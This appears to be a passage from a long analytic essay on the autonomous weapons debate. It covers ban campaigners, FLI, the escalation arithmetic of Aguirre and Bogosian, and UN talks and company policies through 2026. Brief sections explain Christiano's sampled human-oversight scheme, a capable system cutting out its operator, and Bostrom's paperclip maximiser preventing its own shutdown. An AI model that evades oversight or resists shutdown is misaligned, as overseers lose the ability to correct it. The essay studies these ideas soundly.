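Russell complained that both sides had ended up arguing about accuracy. His example was the Kargu drones in Libya, which was under a complete UN arms embargo. On his reading of the UN report, the drones deliberately attacked fighters who were in full retreat, which the laws of war forbid when there is no military need. More accurate drones would only have killed more of the fighters. Russell thought the larger issue was that the weapons would change the balance of power among states and armed groups and threaten people's security. He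 was still arguing from human rights, but now from the right to "security of person" in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

Paul Christiano, the Berkeley doctoral student who had won an FLI grant, made nearly the same complaint in *Human in counterfactual loop*, published on Arbital, a website that explained ideas about alignment. He feared that the debate about human rights violations was obscuring "a more serious concern", that the weapons could make killing people far cheaper and less risky.

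The campaigners had good reasons for their approach, since they were addressing a body whose treaty deals with unnecessary suffering and harm to civilians, and whose diplomats already used the language of the laws of war. Russell also came to value the moral argument more than his talk of self-interest suggests. He thought the bans on chemical and biological weapons had worked partly because of their "moral simplicity". Those bans forbid armies to use even irritant gases that many countries allow their police to use at home. By contrast, he expected manufacturers to push constantly against a rule that banned only small autonomous weapons, and he thought a black market was likely. He was therefore relying on moral stigma to make governments keep a treaty that his strategic argument might persuade them to sign.

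### Ban supporters who doubted superintelligence

Both the campaigners and FLI disliked the *Terminator* films, but they disagreed about what the films distracted people from. Sharkey said in 2009 that the danger was people giving "dumb" machines the capacity to kill, not super-intelligent robots taking over the world. He said no software could judge whether an attack was proportionate or reliably tell a civilian from a soldier. He complained that the armed forces themselves had "a strange view of AI based on science fiction".

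FLI announced its grants in 2015, the week a new *Terminator* film opened. In the press release, Max Tegmark said the danger of the film's scenario was that it "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". One of the funded projects was about keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values, which Sharkey would have considered much closer to the film's scenario than Tegmark did.

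Toby Walsh gave his own doubts about superintelligence in a paper for the American AI society's conference in February 2016, about half a year after he had helped to launch the weapons letter. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, defined the singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself to be more intelligent, after which its intelligence grows exponentially and soon far exceeds ours. He gave six reasons to think this improbable:

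- Speed is not intelligence. A dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess.
- Human intelligence is one point on a wide spectrum, and there is no reason to suppose that progress takes off once machines pass it.
- Getting better at a task is different from getting better at learning. Neural networks had learned to recognise speech, but people had made all the improvements to the networks' learning methods.
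- Returns may diminish. Suppose the first redesign adds half to a machine's intelligence, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to more than 1, so the machine never gets beyond twice its original intelligence.
- Intelligence may have natural limits, just as people seem unable to keep up more than 100 to 250 stable relationships.
- Some problems are so hard that even exponential growth in computing power would not solve them.

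The third point was fair in 2016 but is now outdated, because AI systems do part of the research that produces their successors. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Yampolskiy answered all six points with arguments from a paper he had released a year before Walsh's. He had raised similar objections himself but still thought a singularity was more likely than not.

Walsh disputed how fast machines would improve. He expected them to exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, although in 2018 he told FLI's podcast that matching it would take 50 to 100. Bostrom's argument about the paperclip maximiser assumes a system that can outwit people, but it doesn't depend on how soon that system is built. Slow progress would give people more time to notice a badly chosen goal, which matters a great deal, but it would not correct the goal. A reader could accept all six of Walsh's points and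 still want to fund alignment research. Walsh ended by urging people to plan for nearer effects, including the large impact that "even quite limited AI" was likely to have on war.

Mark Bishop, a professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths in London, went further than Walsh. He belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and signed the 2015 letter. In *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, a 2014 article for New Scientist, he called Stephen Hawking's warning about AI "simultaneously wrong and right". He thought Hawking was wrong because computers lacked understanding, consciousness and mathematical insight, and so would never match the whole of the human mind. On understanding, he relied on the American philosopher John Searle, who had argued that a program could correctly answer questions about Chinese stories without understanding any Chinese.

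Progress in AI mathematics has made Bishop's third point much harder to defend. The other two do not really answer Bostrom, whose paperclip maximiser has to be good at getting paperclips but need not understand or feel anything. Bishop made a more relevant objection in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, a longer version of the article. He argued that a robot that cannot form its own goals would have no reason to subjugate people unless an engineer had programmed it to. Peter Asaro, another campaigner, similarly told a journalist that "systems are not good at coming up with their own goals", as quoted in Stanford CIS's *How Scared Should I Be of the Singularity?* But in Bostrom's example, people supply the goal. The machine works out only the steps towards it, one of which is to stop people from switching it off.

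### Losing control to stupid machines

Bishop thought Hawking was right that AI could threaten humanity's existence, but he expected the threat to come from autonomous weapons. In TechRadar's *Don't rage against the machine*, he said he was "sceptical of the wilder claims" of some of the letter's proponents, and that arming and deploying such weapons carried extremely serious dangers, "perhaps existential".

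Bishop feared what poorly designed machines might do to one another. In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon kept raising their prices in response to each other until a scholarly book about flies cost almost $23.7 million. He imagined a similar escalation between armed robots on the border between North and South Korea, where a small incursion might lead to a nuclear confrontation. This scenario requires neither malicious owners nor highly intelligent machines, but both countries would have had to automate much more for it to happen. According to the news report he quotes, people in a command centre operated the South Korean guns by remote control.

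Mark Gubrud, a member of the same committee, used stock trading as his example. In 2010 automated traders caused a "flash crash" in which the Dow Jones index quickly lost almost a tenth of its value. The market recovered most of the loss, but Gubrud pointed out that nuclear powers might not recover from a "flash war" between their autonomous weapons. FLI had funded research on the financial version of this problem, giving Michael Wellman a grant in 2015 to study how programs that trade faster than people can react might destabilise markets.

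Among the campaigners, Gubrud came closest to connecting the two dangers. He wrote the New Atlantis account of Russell's 2015 speech in Geneva, and he thought China's statement there, which cited the warnings about superintelligence, was perhaps the most significant of the meeting. In his own argument, though, the "out-of-control war machines" were ordinary weapons reacting to one another too quickly for anyone to intervene. He and Bostrom both feared a loss of control, but a treaty could prevent the loss Gubrud described by keeping such weapons out of service.

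### How the press ran them together

TechRadar's article shows how easily journalists mixed up the two subjects. It begins with warnings about superintelligence from Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates, then quotes Bishop on drones that fire because an algorithm, not a person, has decided to. It ends by reassuring readers that a human, "and not an algorithm", will probably decide whether to inflict any damage. That is a reasonable answer to someone who fears a robot uprising, but the weapons campaign existed because humans might not make that decision. The article also says that none of the famous people who had issued warnings was an expert in AI, although it had already quoted the Independent article that Hawking wrote with Russell, an AI researcher.

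A Scientific American article moved from the alignment problem to autonomous weapons within a few lines. It gave Tegmark's comic example of a car that, told to reach the airport as fast as possible, might deliver its passenger "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit". It then turned to "bigger dangers", citing the July 2015 letter and weapons that terrorists would love to have. The article did not distinguish a car that fails by obeying too literally from a weapon that is dangerous when it does what a terrorist wants. The National illustrated an article about the singularity with a photograph of what the caption called a "robot" activist for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

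The organisers had made this confusion likely. The Campaign's name brings to mind the films its leaders disliked, and FLI worked on both subjects with some of the same famous supporters. The confusion hurt Sharkey and Bishop most. They wanted to draw attention to weapons that armies could soon build, but kept having to answer questions about machines they thought nobody would ever build.

### Arms races

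Both sides made similar arguments about competition. The 2015 letter warned of a race between armies, and people worried about superintelligence expected one between laboratories or countries, with each cutting corners on safety for fear that a rival would finish first.

The two races would do harm in different ways, however. A country that stays out of a weapons race may face a better-armed enemy, so it has a solid reason to join. If Bostrom is right about superintelligence, the winner of a race to build it could create a machine that kills everyone, including its builders. A government that believed this would have a selfish reason to slow down even if its rivals did not, but in 2015 most AI researchers did not believe it. The danger of autonomous weapons was much easier to believe in, but each government could hope that it would fall on somebody else.

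### What happened to human control

Heather Roff and Paul Christiano both won FLI grants in 2015 for work on meaningful human control, but took the idea in nearly opposite directions. FLI lists $136,918 for Roff's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, though Popular Science reported $104,000 at the time. Christiano received $50,000.

Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 wrote a briefing paper for diplomats in April 2016, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*. It kept Article 36's view that pressing a fire button without understanding the situation is not control. It also expanded the group's earlier requirements, adding that the technology should be predictable and transparent and that people should have the chance to intervene in time.

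Roff also examined 284 weapons from the five largest arms-exporting countries. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) reports that she scored each one on how far it could move by itself, find targets, and set goals or make plans. Most "smart" weapons scored well on moving and finding targets, but few if any could set goals. Roff saw a trend towards weapons that adapt while in use and receive "vaguer tasks". A vaguer order leaves the machine more to interpret, so with this trend weapons designers begin to face the alignment problem. Roff was not worried about machines with ambitions of their own. She said "That's just not going to happen" of a joke scenario from the British defence ministry, in which someone walks into a hangar and finds that the aircraft has gone off to war by itself.

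Christiano was thinking about much more capable systems, and human control was his starting point. In *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), he accepts that people stay safe if every decision reflects what a human operator wants and the AI only supplies advice and abilities. But this becomes slow and expensive as AI improves. A system that acts alone is faster, but dangerous if it has the wrong goal. Christiano proposed a system in between, which does what its operator would have told it to do if consulted.

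He explained on Arbital how this could work. Before each decision, the system flips a biased coin that comes up heads perhaps once in 100,000 times. If it comes up heads, the system sends the case to a human, who can take hours to think it over. Either way, the system predicts what the human would say if consulted and immediately acts on that prediction. If a warehouse full of machines made a million decisions a day, one person would review about ten of them.

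The rare consultations keep the system's predictions grounded, because they are about something that might really happen. They also give the system examples to learn from and keep the operator in practice. Christiano suggested that the operator could in principle be a whole democracy, since the answer can arrive long after the decision.

The scheme depends on the system predicting people well, so a weak predictor will make mistakes that a human would have caught. Christiano argued that such a system would at least be trying to do what the operator wanted. He also admitted that the scheme would not stop a capable system that wanted to cut its operator out. Designers would have to make sure it had no reason to, which is the hard part of the alignment problem.

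He thought his idea could answer the most common human rights objections to autonomous weapons, if the machine passed a test. Researchers would record the circumstances of real decisions and see whether the AI or a soldier under pressure came closer to what a person would decide after long thought. If the AI did better, he thought the objection to letting it decide would be "substantially weaker".

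Roff and Moyes could not have accepted this. In nearly all cases, nobody in Christiano's scheme even presses the button, so a drone that used it would be an autonomous weapon by the usual definition. Roff held that a commander has a duty to weigh each attack and that "you can't offload your moral obligation to a non-moral agent". For her, control means a responsible person makes the decision, whereas for Christiano it means the decision comes out as that person would want. His version suits machines that make millions of small choices, such as what to buy, but it is much harder to accept for killing unless one thinks only the result matters.

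Alignment researchers kept working on similar problems. A 2016 research agenda from the Berkeley institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found (Taylor et al., 2016) included "robust human imitation" and "informed oversight" among its eight topics.

### Attempts to bring the two sides together

By the end of the decade, people often described this division as one between "near-term" and "long-term" concerns about AI. Carina Prunkl, who worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Jess Whittlestone, at a Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence, reviewed the argument in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020). They give autonomous weapons as a standard example of a near-term issue.

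Others had already proposed a reconciliation. Seth Baum, who had an FLI grant to study how people might build superintelligence, divided researchers into "presentists" and "futurists". Prunkl and Whittlestone describe real hostility between the two groups. Some on the near-term side called superintelligence a distraction, and some on the other side replied that it mattered far more than any present problem. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh also saw two seemingly separate communities and wanted to bring them together.

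Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the labels "near-term" and "long-term" were part of the trouble, because they mix up four questions: whether the concern is about today's AI or much more advanced systems, whether the effects will come soon or last far into the future, how certain the effects are, and how extreme they could be. As an example, they describe how Oren Etzioni used a survey to argue that superintelligence was not coming soon and so was no threat. Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, replied that Bostrom had never claimed it was imminent.

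The four questions also help explain the quarrel over weapons. The child with a toy gun and Russell's swarm involve much the same technology, but the child's death is easy to foresee and would be the only one, while the swarm is speculative and could kill a city. The swarm is therefore closer to superintelligence than to the toy gun in scale. This is why FLI could include weapons among its extreme risks without contradicting itself, and why Russell could support the Campaign's treaty while thinking the Campaign had chosen the wrong reason for it.

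Clearer labels would have prevented some arguments, particularly Etzioni's, but they would not settle how much attention an uncertain catastrophe deserves compared with a likely smaller harm. The two agendas would also still need different remedies. A researcher who accepted all of Prunkl and Whittlestone's points would have to choose whether to spend a month on treaty language or on Christiano's prediction problem.

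Their most useful suggestion for the weapons debate is that today's AI may have effects that last for generations, which people on both sides tend to neglect. They mention inequality and privacy. Another possible example is Paul Scharre's worry that a dictatorship with automated weapons would no longer depend on soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Such a government might be very hard to remove, even without superintelligence.

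## Do autonomous weapons matter to someone whose main concern is human extinction?

A drone war could kill hundreds of thousands of people without ending or permanently crippling humanity, so someone who ranks dangers by those outcomes needs another reason to care about autonomous weapons. In 2020, FLI co-founder Anthony Aguirre wrote that he had "the strong impression" that some people in the effective altruism movement doubted the issue's importance, although he had not seen anyone make that case in detail. A reader then directed him to two posts by Kyle Bogosian on the movement's forum.

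Aguirre gave three reasons to care: cheap drones could become weapons of mass destruction, autonomous weapons could start a war between nuclear powers, and a treaty on them would give governments practice for controlling advanced AI. The argument about mass destruction depends on his disputed estimate that each death would cost $400. The argument about war is better than the one about practice, though it depends on a change in the probability of war that nobody can measure. The argument about practice has held up poorly since he made it.

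### Bogosian's case for the weapons

Bogosian wrote his first post after the founders' letter of August 2017. He had served in a field artillery unit, and he disclosed that he had just begun work on a research proposal for the US Army. He thought effective altruists should not spend effort on a ban.

He was dismissive of the idea that death by machine is a special wrong. In an artillery strike, he said, an officer asks for fire, a separate team checks the coordinates for civilians and friendly troops, and the gun crews carry out the order. Nobody in this chain decides whether each killing is moral. When innocent people die, a commander is often blamed for poor procedures, and in his view an engineer could be blamed in the same way. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks soldiers deliberate over every shot. It is a weaker objection to Article 36's standard, because the people in his example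 know what they are firing at and have to answer for it.

Bogosian then asked whether the weapons would make war deadlier overall. Suppose half of the people a war kills are civilians. If machines replaced every soldier, each war would kill half as many people, so total deaths would rise only if wars became more than twice as common. If three-quarters of the dead were civilians, an increase of more than a third in the number of wars would be enough. In a longer review, he found that the civilian share of deaths in recent wars ranged from 0.3 per cent in the Falklands to around 80 per cent in Kosovo. He admitted that these figures leave out later deaths from disease and ruined public services. Including those deaths would weaken his case, because they fall mostly on civilians.

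He also pointed out that remotely piloted weapons keep soldiers safe too. If governments go to war more readily when their own troops are out of danger, banning only autonomous weapons would not stop them. The Campaign has no easy answer to this, though it never relied much on the argument that safer troops make war more likely.

Bogosian even saw a benefit for AI safety. He thought no machine would face stricter demands for reliability than one built to kill people, and that ethics panels and international watchdogs would be watching. Researchers could then apply the resulting standards to civilian AI. This is easier to believe of an open democracy in peacetime than of an army at war, which has reason to hide its failures and to field whatever works well enough.

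In his longer review, he concluded that the weapons were more likely to be good than bad, with enough uncertainty that a person could reasonably be neutral. He thought critics should worry less about accidents and more about who would control the weapons in a struggle for power inside a country. Paul Scharre described the same danger, that rulers would no longer need soldiers willing to fire on a crowd. A dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would count as an existential risk, so on this point the sceptic had found a more direct link to existential risk than Aguirre, the advocate. Aguirre gave the subject one sentence, saying it was unclear whether such power over citizens would make states more or less stable.

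### How the weapons might start a larger war

Aguirre expected autonomous weapons to lower several barriers to violence. An attacker would risk no pilots, spend little and be harder to identify. Assassinations would become easier, and political systems react unpredictably to them. The major powers could also lose an advantage that took them decades to build, because the new weapons would improve as fast as software.

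Aguirre worried most about what happens when both sides have autonomous weapons. An army wants to know in advance how its own weapons will behave, but an enemy who also knows can exploit that knowledge. Each side then has a reason to let its weapons act unpredictably, and faster than the other side's. He thought the weapons would end up reacting to one another in ways nobody had foreseen and too quickly for anyone to step in. Any army that kept the ability to pause would be at a disadvantage. Mark Gubrud's "flash war" is the same idea, but Aguirre also explained why armies might knowingly make their weapons less predictable.

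Bogosian doubted that autonomous weapons would make crises less stable. He reasoned that if armies trusted machines to replace soldiers, the machines would probably be at least as good at avoiding mistakes. He accepted that violence could break out faster, but argued that a government that has lost only machines faces less pressure to retaliate, and that its rival can compensate it for machines but not for lives.

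One case fits his argument. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the likely deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. However, Trump had hours to think about it. Aguirre fears fights between machines that would be over before a president heard of them, and no incident has yet tested that.

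Bogosian also asked how weapons safe and anonymous enough for leaders to use freely could be provocative enough to cause escalation. Both can be true. A leader may be right that any one strike is unlikely to cause a war, and for that reason order a hundred strikes, which together carry a larger risk.

Many governments now share the worry. In November 2025, a UN General Assembly committee passed a resolution on autonomous weapons that lists the risks of miscalculation and of "lowering the threshold for and escalation of conflicts", as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Countries were more divided about the link to nuclear weapons. On the same day, the committee voted 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems. A broader resolution on military AI passed by 166 to 5, according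 to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers, opposed both the nuclear command resolution and the broader one.

### The escalation sum

Aguirre tried to weigh the soldiers whom the weapons would save against the people a nuclear war would kill. Let *N* be the number of soldiers' lives saved by sending machines, *M* the number of deaths in a nuclear war, and *p* the chance that the conflict leads to one if people do the fighting. Let *d* be the amount by which autonomous weapons raise that chance. The expected deaths are then:

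- with soldiers: *N* + *pM*
- with autonomous weapons: (*p* + *d*)*M*

Subtracting the first line from the second gives *dM* − *N*. The weapons cause more deaths than they prevent when *dM* is greater than *N*, that is, when *d* is greater than *N*/*M*.

Suppose autonomous weapons would spare 50,000 soldiers in a war, and a nuclear war would kill 4 billion people. The weapons would then do net harm if they raised the chance of nuclear war by more than 1 in 80,000, or 0.00125 percentage points.

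Aguirre printed the difference as *d*(*M* − *N*) by mistake. In his version there is no threshold, and any increase in the risk, however small, makes the weapons a net loss. If the weapons raise the chance by one in a million, the expected loss is 4,000 lives and the saving is 50,000, a net saving of 46,000. Aguirre's formula gives a net loss of about 4,000. His conclusion that a small rise in risk outweighs the lives saved still holds after the correction, because the threshold is so low.

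Bogosian replied with an estimate for the whole world. About 87,000 people a year were dying in conflicts involving states. If automation cut that by a quarter, it would save 21,750 lives a year, or roughly 650,000 over thirty years. If a nuclear war would kill 4 billion people, the threshold is about 0.016 percentage points, or one in 6,000. That is thirteen times the threshold in the example of a single war, but still very low.

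Aguirre had cited estimates that a nuclear war between major powers would kill between 1 and 7 billion people, and that the chance of one over the next few decades was between 0.5 and 20 per cent. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth of its value, the expected number of deaths would rise by between 500,000 and about 150 million. Bogosian thought the middle of that range misleading and suggested 40 million, assuming a 10 per cent chance of war and 4 billion deaths. That is about sixty times his own estimate of lives saved, which exceeds the extra expected deaths only at the very bottom of Aguirre's range. He accepted that the extra deaths would outweigh the lives saved if the risk really rose by a tenth, but considered a tenth too pessimistic.

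So Bogosian can't defend the weapons by showing that they would save more soldiers. His case requires that they barely change the risk of nuclear war or reduce it. He thinks they might reduce it, since losing machines is easier to accept than losing people. In that case *d* is negative, and the weapons save lives both in battle and by making nuclear war less likely. The argument is about whether *d* is positive or negative, but nobody knows how to detect a change of one in 6,000 in the chance of something that has never happened.

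The same arithmetic would also be a reason to oppose any other military technology that anyone suspects of slightly raising the risk of nuclear war. Bogosian similarly objected that advocates should compare their cause with hypersonic missiles and AI-enabled cyberweapons. Aguirre agreed that other technologies deserved more attention but did not see that as a reason to ignore autonomous weapons.

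Four billion deaths would also leave about half of humanity alive. Someone concerned strictly with extinction has to add another step to the argument, such as a collapse from which the survivors never recover, or a war that makes governments reckless in building AI. Aguirre called international instability a "critical risk factor" for such outcomes, which is a more modest claim than saying the weapons themselves threaten extinction.

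Ruhl (2022), in *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, also thought the risk of great-power war and nuclear war was much of the problem, but he gave donors different advice from Aguirre. He recommended research on these risks and confidence-building measures, which are modest arrangements to prevent misunderstandings between rivals. He preferred working with the most important governments to seeking agreement among all of them, so someone can accept the whole escalation argument and still think a UN treaty is the wrong remedy.

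### A treaty as a rehearsal

Aguirre's other argument starts from the similarities between autonomous weapons and artificial general intelligence. Competitors may race to build either one, governments and armies will probably be involved, and secrecy will make it hard to know what a rival has. He also thought both would be dangerous at first because they were incompetent, and later because they were competent. Toby Walsh had made the same point about autonomous weapons alone.

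Aguirre doubted that institutions to govern very capable AI would appear quickly when governments needed them. Civilian bodies such as the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries that has drawn up AI principles, tend to leave out military matters because that makes agreement easier. They therefore get no practice with the questions of national power that would dominate the worst kind of AI race. Weapons talks have to deal with those questions. Aguirre also considered autonomous weapons the easiest possible opportunity for a "win" among military powers, because most AI researchers opposed them, the public disliked them and few companies had a stake in them. An interviewer on a Future of Life Institute podcast raised much the same idea, asking Scharre how important a "first step" the weapons were for AI governance.

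Aguirre wanted governments to start by banning small autonomous weapons designed to kill people, because rulers could easily abuse them and they gave the major powers little advantage. Automated missile defences would stay legal even though they also choose their own targets, and negotiators would work out the cases in between.

He also saw a technical parallel. Suppose a commander gives an autonomous weapon an illegal order. A weapon built to refuse such orders is an armed machine that can defy its operators, which is what alignment researchers are trying to avoid. But a weapon built always to obey replaces a soldier who might have refused. Designers of advanced AI face the same choice whenever the person giving instructions may be the danger.

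Bogosian drew the opposite lesson. He argued that people will want to develop general AI safely, so they should practise by developing military AI safely, and a ban would remove that opportunity. He also asked what anyone had learned from the landmine treaty that would help with advanced AI. Aguirre preferred the treaty against biological weapons as a model. He said a ban on some weapons would leave plenty of others to practise on, and that the skill worth practising was agreeing with rivals on which decisions people may hand to machines.

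Bogosian especially doubted that this would be easy. He said that defence companies would come to support the weapons, and that agreement would get harder "in proportion to their battlefield utility".

### The objections on LessWrong

Aguirre posted the essay on LessWrong too, where readers cared a great deal about superintelligence and were less friendly to treaties.

Ben Pace, who works on the site, put the chance that the first sufficiently powerful AI would come out of science, engineering or commercial services at 30 per cent or more. He did not see why treaties about warfare would be the right tool in that case. Aguirre accepted the point and wrote that if the private sector built such AI with little military involvement, the work on weapons would set less of a precedent and bodies like the OECD would matter more. He wanted to prepare for several possibilities.

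Pace also thought nobody had a rule that would work. Requiring a human in the loop seemed too weak to him, because an army could comply by having someone in an office press "confirm" every time. Article 36 had raised the same problem in 2013 and described what real control would require, so the objection applies more to the slogan than to the campaigners' detailed proposals. Pace added that campaigners should write a workable rule before starting a campaign. Aguirre answered that getting experts into a room had produced "all sorts of good ideas".

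Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made a broader objection. He believed that most regulation did more harm than good, and that anyone lobbying for a new rule had to show that it would be an exception. FLI's viral videos and strong rhetoric had not persuaded him that it had done so. He thought a bad treaty on weapons would also damage the cause he cared about more, because the same people would later ask governments to regulate advanced AI and would have used up their credibility.

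Aguirre replied that it is impossible to have no policy on weapons, because armies will adopt one anyway. He thought the right comparison was arms control, where the treaties on biological weapons and outer space had made the world safer without hurting industry. Habryka considered the space treaty a poor example because the lawyers he had consulted found it hopelessly ambiguous. Aguirre and Pace also disagreed about whether goodwill for such agreements is limited, so that a weapons treaty would use it up, or whether each agreement makes the next one easier. Neither offered evidence, and the answer may well depend on whether the first agreement succeeds.

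Another reader feared that a treaty would only delay autonomous weapons, because universities, farm-drone companies and Amazon were all working on the navigation software such weapons need, and attaching a small bomb to a drone is not difficult. The reader still thought delay "very worthwhile". Aguirre conceded that determined people would get them, but he saw a great difference between amateurs making a few and major powers making them openly in large numbers. Scharre and Russell had both accepted something similar about small attacks.

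The essay did not change much in technical research, either. One alignment researcher found it fairly persuasive but said it would not affect his work, because making weapons behave as intended was part of the problem he was already studying.

### What the talks have shown since 2017

In 2017 Russell thought a ban within ten years was less likely than not. The CCW's members have now given themselves until 2028 to produce a text, so a ban by the end of 2027 would have to come from outside the CCW.

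The talks did produce eleven non-binding guiding principles, which the members endorsed in 2019. These include that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. At the review conference in December 2021, a large group of countries wanted to begin negotiating rules, but Russia and others prevented it.

Supporters of a treaty then went to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto but resolutions on such matters are not binding. The Assembly's disarmament committee passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023, with 164 votes in favour, 5 against and 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. The committee has passed one every year since, with 161 votes in favour in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in 2026 (the 2026 figure is from Stop Killer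 Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Support has been very large from the beginning but has not grown.

Which countries stayed outside the majority matters more than how large it was. When the full Assembly voted in December 2024, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, but Human Rights Watch (2024) listed China, India, Iran, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine among the 15 that abstained, and noted that many of these states were investing heavily in military AI. The United States neither voted against nor abstained, but a year later it joined Russia in opposing the two related resolutions on military AI.

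In September 2026 the CCW's expert group agreed on a text that defines autonomous weapons. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) counts 128 countries and describes the text as a first step towards possible treaty talks. The definition removed the British government's old excuse that nobody could define the weapons. But the United States and Russia had forced negotiators to take out important safeguards, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). These included a requirement that people review targets chosen by AI, which is a large part of what Article 36 meant by control.

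Two months later the CCW held its next review conference in Geneva. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. Halfway through the week, 98 countries supported binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A dozen countries wanted to finish negotiations within a year. Løvold describes how little of this was left by Saturday morning. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening the important parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats put around disputed wording. On Friday the text became a plan for a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain.

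The majority then gradually gave way through the night. The protocol became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock the draft still contained the words "prohibitions and restrictions", but by half past three those words and "negotiate" were gone. Delegates said the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow allowing him to agree to negotiations of any kind.

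Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations under way by the end of 2026, when he leaves office. Max Tegmark complained that governments had agreed to keep talking "while these weapons enable atrocities", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

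This is poor evidence for Aguirre's claim that autonomous weapons were the easiest place to win agreement among military powers. Bogosian's prediction has been more accurate. The war in Ukraine has made drones far more useful to armies than they were in 2020, and Ukraine, which has good reason to fear Russian weapons, abstained in 2024. The failure may be partly due to the CCW's rules, which let one delegation without instructions block everyone else. But under a different procedure, the United States and Russia would have lost the vote and still opposed binding rules.

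Løvold concludes that serious governments will have to negotiate in another forum, as they did over landmines. The 98 countries could write a treaty among themselves, and it might stigmatise the weapons, as Walsh hopes. But it would be much less useful as a rehearsal, because Aguirre wanted practice in getting rival military powers to restrain themselves, and a treaty without the United States, Russia and China would not provide any.

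His preferred model, the treaty against biological weapons, came only after Nixon had decided the United States was safer without them. No major military power has reached that conclusion about autonomous weapons. Governments might reach it more easily about superintelligence if they came to believe it could kill the people who built it. So a failure to agree a treaty on autonomous weapons does not prove that a treaty on advanced AI would fail too.

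### What the companies did

Voluntary promises by companies were another way to practise restraint, but they have not lasted well. After the protests over Project Maven in 2018, Google published principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025. In the post announcing the change, Demis Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika cited global competition in AI and said companies and governments in democracies should work together on national security. Hassabis had made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind to Google and had signed the 2015 letter against autonomous weapons. The new principles call for "appropriate human oversight", a phrase about as open to interpretation as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". The change did not commit Google to building autonomous weapons, and DeepMind's 2018 pledge against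 them was a separate commitment.

The Pentagon barred Anthropic's model and named the company a supply-chain risk in early 2026 because it held to its restrictions. Anthropic then sued the government. Its reason for refusing was narrower than the Campaign's. In a public statement that February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to run them. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making it more reliable. This is an argument about accidents, and by itself it gives no reason to refuse once the weapons work reliably. Russell thought arguments of this kind would lose their force as the software improved.

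OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at the height of the dispute. OpenAI says the contract forbids using its models to direct autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's directive allows autonomous weapons after a senior review, so the strength of this protection depends on the Pentagon's own choices.

The episode bears on Pace's doubt about military treaties. Private companies did build the most capable AI, as he had thought quite likely, and the armed forces became their customers. Aguirre had allowed that weapons diplomacy would be less relevant if military involvement turned out to be secondary. Military involvement has not been secondary for Anthropic, but the company's dispute was with its own government over the terms of a contract, and the talks in Geneva offered no practice for that.
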